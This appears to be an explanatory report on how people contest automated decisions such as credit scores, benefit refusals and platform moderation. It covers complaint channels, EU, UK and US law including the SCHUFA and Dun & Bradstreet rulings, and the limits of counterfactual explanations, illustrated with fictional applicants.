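# Contesting Automated Decisions: How People Challenge or Praise AI Systems, and What Research Shows

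## What it means to contest an automated decision, and the channels for doing it

An automated decision is a decision about or affecting a person that software makes wholly or largely on its own. Benefit offices, banks, insurers, employers and social media platforms use such software for tasks such as scoring loan applications, sorting job candidates, removing posts and flagging welfare claims as possible fraud. A car that brakes by itself also makes decisions that affect the people in and around it. The person a decision is about is called the decision subject. To contest a decision is to dispute it and ask someone to review it, change it or pay compensation for it.

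A complaint differs from an appeal, though people often use the words interchangeably. A complaint is a statement of dissatisfaction to a company, a regulator or an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates grievances against organisations), and it need not include a request to reverse a decision. An appeal is a request to reconsider a particular decision and replace it. Human review means reconsideration by a person with the authority and information to change the result, so a call-centre worker who can only read the screen back to the caller does not provide it.

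Contesting also differs from recourse, which is what people can change about their own situation to get a better decision next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by whether the person accepts the original decision as correct. Someone seeking recourse accepts that the bank was right to refuse the loan, pays off a debt and applies again, while someone contesting the refusal believes they would have repaid the loan.

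Scholars disagree about how broadly to define contestability. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it narrowly, as information that a layperson can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. In the broader sense, it is the extent to which a system and the organisation behind it let people dispute decisions effectively. The broader sense is more useful for following what happens to people, because even good information is little help to someone who has no channel for using it.

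### Reversing a decision, changing the system, being heard

Clemens Li, a retired IT consultant in Oldenburg, spent years writing to companies whose online forms rejected his two-letter surname. *Fixing Online Forms Shouldn’t Wait Until Retirement*, published by the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, tells his story. A Bitcoin exchange told him to add a full stop to his name. A scooter-hire company, EWE Go, suggested he type his first and last names together in the surname field. Either workaround would have reversed the decision in his own case by getting him an account, but Li refused both because he wanted the forms to change. In October 2020 a senior manager at EWE Go wrote that the company's form now accepted his name.

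Some people want to change the rule itself, even where the software has applied it correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student who argues that a school should not penalise the use of generative AI in exams at all. This argument may have merit even if the student loses every appeal on the facts.

A separate aim is to be heard, which means having someone with authority listen to the objection and answer it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept decisions when they can question them and get an impartial second look, on a known timetable, with reasons they can follow. This claim is theoretical and needs testing, but it explains why a prompt refund without a reply can leave a person angry.

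An organisation can satisfy one of these aims and ignore the others. It can quietly reverse one refusal but leave the fault in place for everyone else, repair the fault without paying the person who found it, or hear a complaint courteously and change nothing.

### The steps from a decision to a remedy

Nadia, a fictional office cleaner, has applied for housing benefit. Her employer paid her March and April wages together in April. The benefit office's software treats the double payment as her normal monthly income and rejects her claim because the amount is above the limit.

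She has to notice the decision, which is easy because she gets a letter. Other people aren't notified. When an insurer quotes someone a higher price, for example, that person sees only the price. AlgorithmWatch's *Report algorithmic discrimination!* points out that unequal treatment often becomes apparent only when two people compare their experiences of the same system.

Next she has to find out that software made the decision. The letter carries an official's name, so she may well assume that a caseworker read her file. She needs to know because some legal rights apply only to automated decisions, and because a fault in the software probably affects other claimants too.

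Then she must judge that the decision is wrong. The letter gives "income above the limit" as the reason, but not the figure the software used. The legal scholar Riikka Koulu and the sociologist Terhi Esko studied the drafting of Finland's law on automated administration. *Empowering Citizens*, the University of Helsinki's account of their work, raises the question of how people can know when to complain if they don't understand how the decision was made. It adds that people tend to trust computers, which may make them slower to object. Nadia could easily conclude that she had misunderstood the limit.

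A person who thinks an office's automated decision is wrong needs to know whom to contact. The office runs the software, but a contractor may have built it, and the tax authority may have supplied the wage data. AlgorithmWatch (2022) describes a woman in Germany who called a credit-checking company after it turned her down. An employee guessed that the system had probably rejected her because of her age and gender. She could not contest the decision, and she felt that the company had discriminated against her.

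Next, Nadia has to fill in a form, find her payslips and file her challenge before the deadline. Someone then has to review the case, and a reviewer who looks at the same wrong figure will probably confirm the refusal. Finally, she needs a new decision, the missing money and a corrected income record. If the record isn't corrected, the software may refuse her again at the next check.

Long before automated decisions became common, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divided the route from a harmful experience to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is telling oneself that an experience has been harmful. Blaming is holding another person or organisation responsible, in the belief that something could be done about it. Claiming is asking whoever seems responsible for a remedy. A dispute exists only when the other side rejects all or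 part of the claim, and a delay that feels like resistance counts as a rejection. For example, shipyard workers had taken it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation once they stopped regarding this as normal.

Felstiner and colleagues argued that only a small fraction of injurious experiences become disputes, and that most drop out early because people do not see the injury, blame themselves for it, or complain to friends but not to the organisation. If Nadia decides that she filled in the form badly, she will not complain, and the office's complaint statistics will not include her case.

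Even modest losses at each step add up. If four in five people got past each of the seven steps, only about one in five would reach the end, since 0.8 to the seventh power is 0.21. The figures are invented, and real rates will differ from step to step. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, cite real counts for one step from Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of the 245 did not know how to appeal, or expected no answer. Such a survey cannot count people who never noticed that a platform had removed their post. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, raised the same problem for research on grievances in general, and added that the boundaries between naming, blaming and claiming are indistinct. A later review of 572 articles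 that use or cite the framework, *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, also found the process less linear than the original three stages. For example, Nadia might blame the office only after a friend tells her that the same thing happened to him.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, approaches the route from the organisation's side and lists five ways in which it can block a challenge:

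- The person gets no reason.
- The person gets a reason but no means of checking it.
- The person has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- An appeal body exists but has no clear criteria for success.
- The challenge succeeds and nobody corrects the record.

Each stage depends on the one before, so a single failure is enough to stop a challenge. Stewart's list does not show which failure is most common.

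### The channels

| Channel | Who decides | What it can deliver | Does it carry praise? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter to the company or office | Its own staff | Correction, refund, apology, a repaired system | Yes |
| Internal appeal | Another employee or unit, or more software | A new decision | No |
| Data protection or sector regulator | The regulator's officials | Access to data, an order to change a practice, a fine | Sometimes, as general feedback |
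| Ombudsman | The ombudsman | An investigation and usually a recommendation | Rarely |
| Tribunal or court | Tribunal members or judges | A fresh decision, an order to decide again, damages | No |
| Comment in a public proceeding | The agency or parliament writing the rule | A different rule | Yes |
| Collective action | A court, or the parties in a settlement | Money or an injunction for many people | No |
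| The press | Editors, then the organisation under scrutiny | Publicity, and sometimes a quick repair | Yes |

Freiesleben and colleagues expect the person and the decision-maker to settle most disputes by negotiation, out of court, which makes the letter and the internal appeal the most important channels in practice. Nadia's letter gets a standard reply, so she files an internal appeal and encloses her payslips. Whether the appeal works depends on who reviews it. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a review by an algorithm would just produce the same decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes that private companies separate the appeal unit from the rest of the organisation, guarantee reviewers access to the record, and let people take the case to an outside body.

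Such outside bodies exist for some platform decisions in the European Union. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. It often ruled for the user when the platform sent no information about the case.

Regulators look for breaches of the law, and the person who complains may get nothing directly. Germany's Federal Network Agency, which handles complaints about online platforms, reported 842 complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act. It forwarded about 87 of them and opened four proceedings (Kroet, 2025). One proceeding can deal with a fault that many people have reported, so the low number may not be a sign of neglect. Regulators can also be slow. *C068 SCHUFA Holding AG*, a case file from the Austrian privacy group noyb, lists a complaint about access to data held by the German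 credit scorer SCHUFA as still pending after 23 months.

An ombudsman can look for a pattern that no single claimant could see. Lyons and colleagues note that in Australia, individual review gives redress to one person, while the Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate systemic problems. But each ombudsman has a fixed jurisdiction. The European Ombudsman deals with the EU's own institutions and agencies, so Nadia would need a national or local one.

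Australian law also shows why the kind of review matters. In a merits review, a tribunal considers the facts, law and policy and can make a fresh decision. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the process was lawful, and can send the case back to the original decision-maker if it was not. Nadia needs a merits review because her problem is a wrong figure. Courts can also award money. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man whose SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance.

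People turn to collective action mainly because sums that small rarely justify an individual lawsuit. noyb has opened a list for people interested in a possible class action against SCHUFA and estimates typical non-material damages at around €500 each. *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* (Recanati, 2024) describes how Australia's automated welfare debt scheme wrongly flagged more than 381,000 people and also ended in a class action.

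Commenting on a draft law or regulation could lead to a rule that the office must state the income figure in every refusal, though it will not get Nadia her benefit. Few people in her position take part. Koulu and Esko read all the statements submitted on Finland's automated-decision law and found citizens' views "conspicuously absent".

Press coverage of one case can prompt other people to come forward. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme in which a woman spoke about winning damages from the police after being strip-searched during a traffic stop. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories. Publicity can also lead a company to fix only the cases reported. AlgorithmWatch's *In Berlin, Google Maps and TomTom encourage car drivers to disregard the law* reported in 2021 that both services were routing cars through streets reserved for bicycles.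 Google corrected the streets named in the article but kept sending drivers through other bicycle streets elsewhere in Germany. Campaign groups try to make this scrutiny more systematic. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025), for example, guides people who want to investigate and challenge public-sector systems.

The channel a person chooses can change what they want. Felstiner and colleagues observed that victims of job discrimination often begin by demanding the job and later settle for money, and that courts turn a wish for safer products into damages for individuals. If Nadia wins her internal appeal, she gets her benefit, but the software keeps misreading double wage payments. She would have to start again with the ombudsman or a journalist to change that, and by then she may no longer want to.

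People can use only some of these channels to give praise. A driver can write to a carmaker about a crash that automatic braking prevented, or describe it in a public consultation. An appeal requires an adverse decision, so a claimant who got a good result from the software has nothing to appeal. The records of appeal bodies and courts therefore contain almost nothing about satisfied people.

### Unding, a messenger for complaints

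In early 2021, AlgorithmWatch launched Unding (German for an outrageous absurdity), a German-only service for people who did not know where to contest an automated decision. Users described their problem in a chat-style form that covered predefined cases, and the software turned their answers into an email to the responsible company or authority. On *Unding.de*, AlgorithmWatch also promised follow-up messages and help with official replies.

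Unding appears to have closed. AlgorithmWatch had only maintained the code since early 2021 and archived it in June 2023, although its website still describes the service as new and in testing. The developers planned a public dashboard showing which organisations resolved which cases but never built it, so there is no public tally of how often forwarding a complaint worked.

AlgorithmWatch now runs a different kind of form, which it announced in *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025). It collects reports of discrimination, investigates them and uses the evidence to press companies and politicians. It refers people to equality bodies and counselling offices for legal advice. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American advocacy group, runs a comparable form called the *Harm Report* and promises a reply within 48 hours on weekdays. Unding tried to get an answer for the person who wrote in, whereas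 the newer AlgorithmWatch form is mainly meant to help change the system, and Nadia would still have to file her own appeal.

### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers study people at different stages of this process. In experiments, they present volunteers with an adverse decision and observe who objects and what kind of review they prefer. Interviews and fieldwork can reach people who gave up before filing anything. Appeal records include only people who filed, but can cover very large numbers of cases. Letters and complaints about cars preserve what people chose to write in their own words, including some praise. Counts of AI-assisted complaints track a recent change in how people file. Court cases, regulators' fines and public inquiries cover the few disputes that went furthest, and sometimes reveal internal documents that no claimant could have obtained alone.

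## What the law lets a person demand

Laws on automated decisions give people rights that can help them get a different result, such as a right to a reason, a copy of the data, reconsideration by a human or a regulator's attention, but rarely a right to the different result itself. The terms differ between the European Union, the United Kingdom and the American states. In the EU, the UK and California, some of the strongest rights do not apply if a human took a real part in the decision.

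### The GDPR and two rulings on credit scores

In Europe, these rights come mainly from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

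An organisation may leave the decision to software in only three cases: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, that law must set out the safeguards, so Nadia, the housing benefit claimant, would have to look for hers in her own country's legislation.

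Lenders often buy scores from another company, so it is unclear who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this question in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had worked out the score. The company gave her the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

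The Court disagreed. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. On SCHUFA's reading, the woman would have had no way to insist on an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank did not know how the score was calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The ruling helps less if a person's lender treats the score as one consideration among several.

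Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The CJEU considered what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company challenged the order, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019.

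CK then tried to get the 2019 decision enforced. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, said the company had told her enough, although the company had told her nothing new since losing. According to the company, certain socio-demographic data had counted equally towards her score. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

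A Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give CK. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

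The CJEU took a narrower view in its ruling of 27 February 2025. It held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step meets that standard, and a company cannot refuse to explain because the process is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Whether such an explanation helps someone challenge a decision is a separate question. If the phone operator had used a different profile from the one CK received, she could also see that profile and have the company explain the difference.

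A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides what the person may see. Austria therefore could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally override a request for access. A judge may still see information that CK never will. By the time of the ruling, she had waited more than five years since her first win in court, and her case still had to go back to the court in Vienna.

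Complaining under Article 77 is cheaper than suing. Anyone who believes an organisation has broken the GDPR in handling their data can complain free of charge to a data protection authority, for example in the country where they live or work. If the authority has neither dealt with the complaint nor reported on its progress within three months, the person can take the authority to court. The authority can order disclosure, as Austria's did for CK, but it does not decide whether a bank should lend.

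Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. One amendment would clarify that an organisation can use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected that this moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 a draft compromise among the member states had apparently dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The existing text applies until the European Parliament and the Council adopt a new one.

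### Explanations under the AI Act and appeals against platforms

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can cover decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not, because it also applies when a human takes part in the decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes software for judging creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 gives no right to a new decision, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right to an explanation.

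Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI products. The complainant does not have to be the person affected, so a charity or a journalist could complain.

Both articles are due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, but the omnibus makes it less clear when people can use Article 86. The EU split the AI Act amendments from the GDPR ones because it needed to extend deadlines due that August, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explained. The Commission had proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, until December 2027 at the latest. Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026, and the member states' representatives confirmed it a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances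 EU AI Act changes* (2026). Since Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, a lender could argue that nobody can use the article until those rules apply. For now, a refused borrower has a stronger case under the GDPR.

Social media users have separate rights under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to run a free complaints system, open to users for at least six months after the platform removes a post or suspends an account. The platform must not decide these complaints by software alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions do not bind the platform. Both rights apply whether a moderator or a program removed the post.

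### The United Kingdom's new Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British bank no longer has to qualify for one of three exceptions before letting software refuse loans.

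Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22B keeps stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. A significant decision that uses such data may be solely automated only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest.

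Under the safeguards in Article 22C, an organisation must tell people about significant decisions that software alone has taken about them, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. These duties also cover decisions authorised by law, so someone in Nadia's position in the UK could rely on Article 22C directly. In this respect, UK law gives people more protection than EU law.

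Article 22D makes the protection less predictable because it lets a minister declare, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on its guidance. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but do not have to follow them, because the CJEU gave both after Brexit.

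### The United States: credit notices, Colorado and California

Americans who are refused credit had a right to know why long before lenders used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. It must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and "you did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to the name of the agency, the score used, a free copy of the report, and the right to dispute errors in it. These rules apply whether software or a person refused the loan. Neither act entitles the applicant to have a human reconsider the application.

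Colorado will add that right on 1 January 2027. In May 2026 the state repealed its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, and replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

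The law covers software that "materially influences" a decision about credit, employment, housing, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. After an adverse decision, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data, and can request a "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision and access to the primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output.

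The organisation must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The law excludes decisions made to prevent fraud, so it may not help someone whose bank has blocked their account on suspicion of fraud. People cannot sue under the law; only the state's attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

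Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared on 11 August. Under the draft, a notice that cites only "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. If the decision rested on an inference or a score, the notice would have to identify the personal data behind it. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the draft rules also provide that the reviewer should, where feasible, be independent of the original decision-maker and able to do the review without the software's help. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that, under the draft, an organisation is presumed to owe a review for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs.

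One sample notice in the draft, addressed to a home buyer, reads "your income is above the program limit of $75,000". It omits the income figure the software used, which is what Nadia was missing. The buyer would have to request the data separately to find a mistake. In *Making review rights usable* (2026), a comment on the rules, Kerry Thornhill of the University of North Texas argued that people need to know the grounds for the particular decision before they can object usefully.

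Business groups, on the other side, objected to a revised draft of 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months to comply. Crenshaw also wanted companies to disclose the categories of data behind a score but not the score itself, because fraudsters and competitors could use scores to work out how a model operates. Under that rule, CK could not have seen that the score in her file contradicted the refusal.

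California's rules also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan compares the two states in *A view from DC* (2026). California generally requires a business either to let people opt out beforehand or to let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. People can also get the output and information about how the system used their data. The rules do not cover insurance or public benefits, and smaller businesses are exempt. They may also do little for someone refused a loan, because California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law already regulates. Colorado's law covers data sets that California's leaves out (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations*, 2026).

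### One refused loan in three places

Tomas, another fictional applicant, asks an online bank for a personal loan in January 2027. The bank's software refuses him within seconds because his credit score is below its cut-off. The scoring company has put another man's unpaid debt on his file.

| | EU | UK | Colorado |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons | An explanation of how the bank and the scoring company used his data | Information about the decision, and an explanation on request | Specific reasons, under federal law |
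| His data | A copy, normally within a month | A copy, normally within a month | His credit report and score, and the data used in the decision |
| The wrong debt | Correction | Correction | Correction |
| A human | Intervention, with the chance to contest | Intervention, with the chance to contest | A review, if commercially reasonable |
| If the bank ignores him | Data protection authority or court | Information Commissioner, Financial Ombudsman Service or court | Attorney general for the state rights; he can sue under the federal credit laws |

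In the EU he can pursue both companies. Under the SCHUFA ruling, he can treat the score as a decision by the scoring company, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling sets out what kind of explanation he can ask for. He should also have a more direct right against the bank under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender's credit check involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review of the decision. He would invoke this right through his own country's legislation.

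Under Colorado's August draft, a lender that sends the federal notice does not have to send a separate state notice if the federal one also explains how to find out which software and data the lender used and how to ask for correction and review.

Wherever he lives, Tomas would do well to get the debt removed before asking for a review, so that the reviewer doesn't see the same low score. Colorado doesn't let people correct scores, but the debt is factual information, which he can correct. His score should rise when it is recalculated without the debt, though the bank can still turn him down.

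### When a human takes part

If a loan officer glances at Tomas's score and confirms the refusal, Tomas keeps his rights to see and correct his data everywhere. His right to contest the bank's decision under the GDPR or the UK's Article 22C depends on whether the glance counts as human involvement. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. California requires a reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the power to change the decision.

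The UK's rules for its intelligence services set the weakest test. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats one of their decisions as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence it. A claim that the decision was entirely automated would therefore fail even if the human never used that opportunity.

There are good reasons to limit which decisions the law covers. Article 22 addresses the danger that nobody has exercised any judgement about the person. Almost every office decision now involves software, and a duty to explain and reconsider all of them would be expensive. Exempting decisions that involve real human judgement also gives organisations a reason to employ competent reviewers. Crenshaw makes this argument against Colorado's revised draft, which presumes material influence whenever a decision-maker has seen a relevant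 output and reached a result consistent with it. An experienced officer who studies the file and agrees with the software would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw suggests that a bank would then have less incentive to pay for careful review, because it would gain nothing by doing so.

Colorado's presumption does address a real problem, since an outsider cannot tell from agreement rates whether an officer read the files. If two officers each confirm 97 of the software's 100 refusals, one may have read every file and found the software nearly always right, while the other read none. The revised draft lets an organisation rebut the presumption with evidence made at the time, such as proof that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. Thornhill's proposal that organisations record what reviewers considered would also help, because it would give the careful officer evidence of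 the review.

The objections to separating fully automated decisions from those involving a person are stronger when that distinction determines who gets an explanation or a correction. The other man's debt harms Tomas just as much whether or not an officer looked at the score. The bank can also avoid the duties that come with full automation by adding a minimal human step. SCHUFA partly addresses this by treating the score as the decision, but only where the officer relies on it heavily.

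Lawmakers can reasonably limit a ban on automated decisions to those made without a human. There is much less reason to limit rights to explanation, correction and review in the same way, and lawmakers have begun to treat them separately. Article 86 of the AI Act, the Consumer Credit Directive and Colorado's law all apply to decisions that a human made with the help of software.

Under the older rules, Tomas has to find out whether the officer did more than click a button. He can use Article 15 to ask the bank whether the decision was automated, but the bank owes him less if it answers that it wasn't.

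## What a person must know to show that a decision is wrong

Tomas, the borrower with another man's debt on his file, may have a legal right to an explanation, but how much it helps depends on what he wants to do with it. Advice on how to get the loan next year may not help him show that the bank was wrong to refuse him this year.

If Tomas seeks recourse, he and the bank want much the same thing, because the bank gains a customer who can repay. Their interests diverge when he contests the refusal, because the bank can lose money and trust if he proves an error. Recourse and contesting also require different facts. Learning that being three years younger would have secured an interview doesn't help a rejected job applicant get one, but it could be the most important fact in an age discrimination claim. Alice Huang and Thomas Grote conclude in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of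 Contestability* that no single explanation can be expected to serve both purposes.

### A true explanation and a false debt

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for a decision to come out otherwise. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 and would have granted it if she had earned £45,000. Everything else about the applicant stays the same, and the ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible.

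They proposed counterfactuals for practical reasons. A model can contain millions of interconnected variables, which a layperson could not follow, and companies guard its workings as trade secrets. A counterfactual avoids both problems because it describes only how the result depends on facts about the person. It also narrows the search for mistakes. A company may hold tens of thousands of items of data about someone, too many for that person to check. If the company says low income led to a refusal, the applicant knows to check the income figure.

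Tomas's case shows where this argument breaks down. Suppose the bank scores applicants on income and debt alone, both in thousands:

Score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt

The bank approves applicants who score at least 9. Its records list Tomas with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, so he scores 15 − 8 = 7 and is refused. The bank tells him he would have got the loan if he had earned 4,000 more. This is true, because an income of 34 gives a score of 17 − 8 = 9. But half of the recorded debt belongs to the other man. With his real debt of 5, Tomas scores 15 − 4 = 11, so he qualified on the income he already had.

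The explanation does not identify the false entry. It leads Tomas to check his recorded income, which is correct, so he may well conclude that the refusal was fair. He could then spend a year working towards a pay rise he did not need.

Tomas would also have qualified with a recorded debt of 7,500, since 15 − 6 = 9. If the bank had given him that counterfactual, he would have known something was wrong, because he owes only 5,000. Which explanation he gets depends on how the bank measures the size of a change. Freiesleben and colleagues, for example, scale each change by how widely the figure varies in the data. By that measure, earning 4,000 more is a smaller change than owing 2,500 less if incomes vary more than 1.6 times as widely as debts, regardless of which figure is wrong.

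Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals. That would work for Tomas, whose score has only two inputs, but with dozens of inputs, most of the explanations would concern entries that are correct. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a mortgage applicant discovers a wrong debt-to-income ratio only if she happens to receive the counterfactual that mentions it. They suggest a simpler solution, in which the bank shows applicants its record, asks whether it is right, and runs the application again if it isn't.

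### What a counterfactual can prove

Counterfactuals are more useful for challenging discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections led to a lawsuit over employers' use of personality tests. Behm needed one particular counterfactual, that he would have got an interview if he had done better on the test. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his result and had little bearing on how well he could do the job.

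An applicant in Behm's position can't count on receiving the right counterfactual. An employer that chooses what to disclose could tell him that a PhD would have got him the job, which may be true but gives him nothing to contest. Checking every possible counterfactual is laborious because characteristics can matter in combination. A rejected applicant might still have been rejected if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but not if she had been both. Two yes-or-no characteristics give three combinations to test, and five give 31.

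Freiesleben and colleagues examined how much a suspicious counterfactual proves. They trained a model on a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for a larger loan of 1,382. They deliberately used an overfitted model, one that follows the quirks of its training data too closely, and chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. So the example shows that such results are possible, but not how common they are.

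If two such similar applications deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval at 1,382. Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented model. Each applicant has a true probability of repaying. The lender should approve anyone at 0.5 or above, but the model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses someone at 0.2 and approves someone at 0.26, although the lender should refuse both. The counterfactual shows that the model has a fault, but not that the refusal was wrong.

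They prove similar limits for two other common explanation methods. LIME estimates which way each factor pushes the result for people similar to the applicant, and Anchors finds a set of conditions that is almost always enough to produce the applicant's result. Both can reveal an error among cases like the applicant's, but neither can show that the applicant's own result is wrong.

Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they require the evidence to show less. Evidence meets their triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and their overturn standard if it is enough to change the decision. The applicant who should have asked for 38 more has good grounds to demand a review, but not the loan.

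### Evidence for overturning a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues then look for evidence that meets the higher standard, and they judge decisions by the decision-maker's own principles. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it cannot know who they are, so it sets a minimum probability of repayment. A decision is "normatively contestable" if it is wrong about the person, for example because the refused applicant would have repaid. It is "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the decision that the person's true data would justify at the bank's threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence: incorrect feature values, predictive multiplicity and overruling evidence.

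An incorrect feature value is a false entry in the data, such as Tomas's debt. It justifies reversing the decision if the correct entry would change the result. If the bank accepted the true debt and still refused him, it would have to question its own model. But some errors don't affect the outcome. If Tomas really owed 8,000, his corrected score would be 8.6 and he would still be refused, though the bank would have to correct his record. To make his case, he must see the figure on file, prove the true one and find out what result the model gives for it.

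Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Developers make many choices that the data do not settle, some as arbitrary as the random number that starts the training. Different choices could have produced another model that was just as accurate overall. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) gives the example of a bank that assesses a 33-year-old unemployed applicant with three equally accurate models and refuses the loan after combining their answers. The applicant could not tell from a bare refusal whether the models had disagreed.

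Suppose a bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 35 would approve Tomas for a loan and 65 would refuse him. If he deserves the loan, 65 models are wrong about him, and if he doesn't, 35 are. So a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance of error is at least as large as the share of models in the minority.

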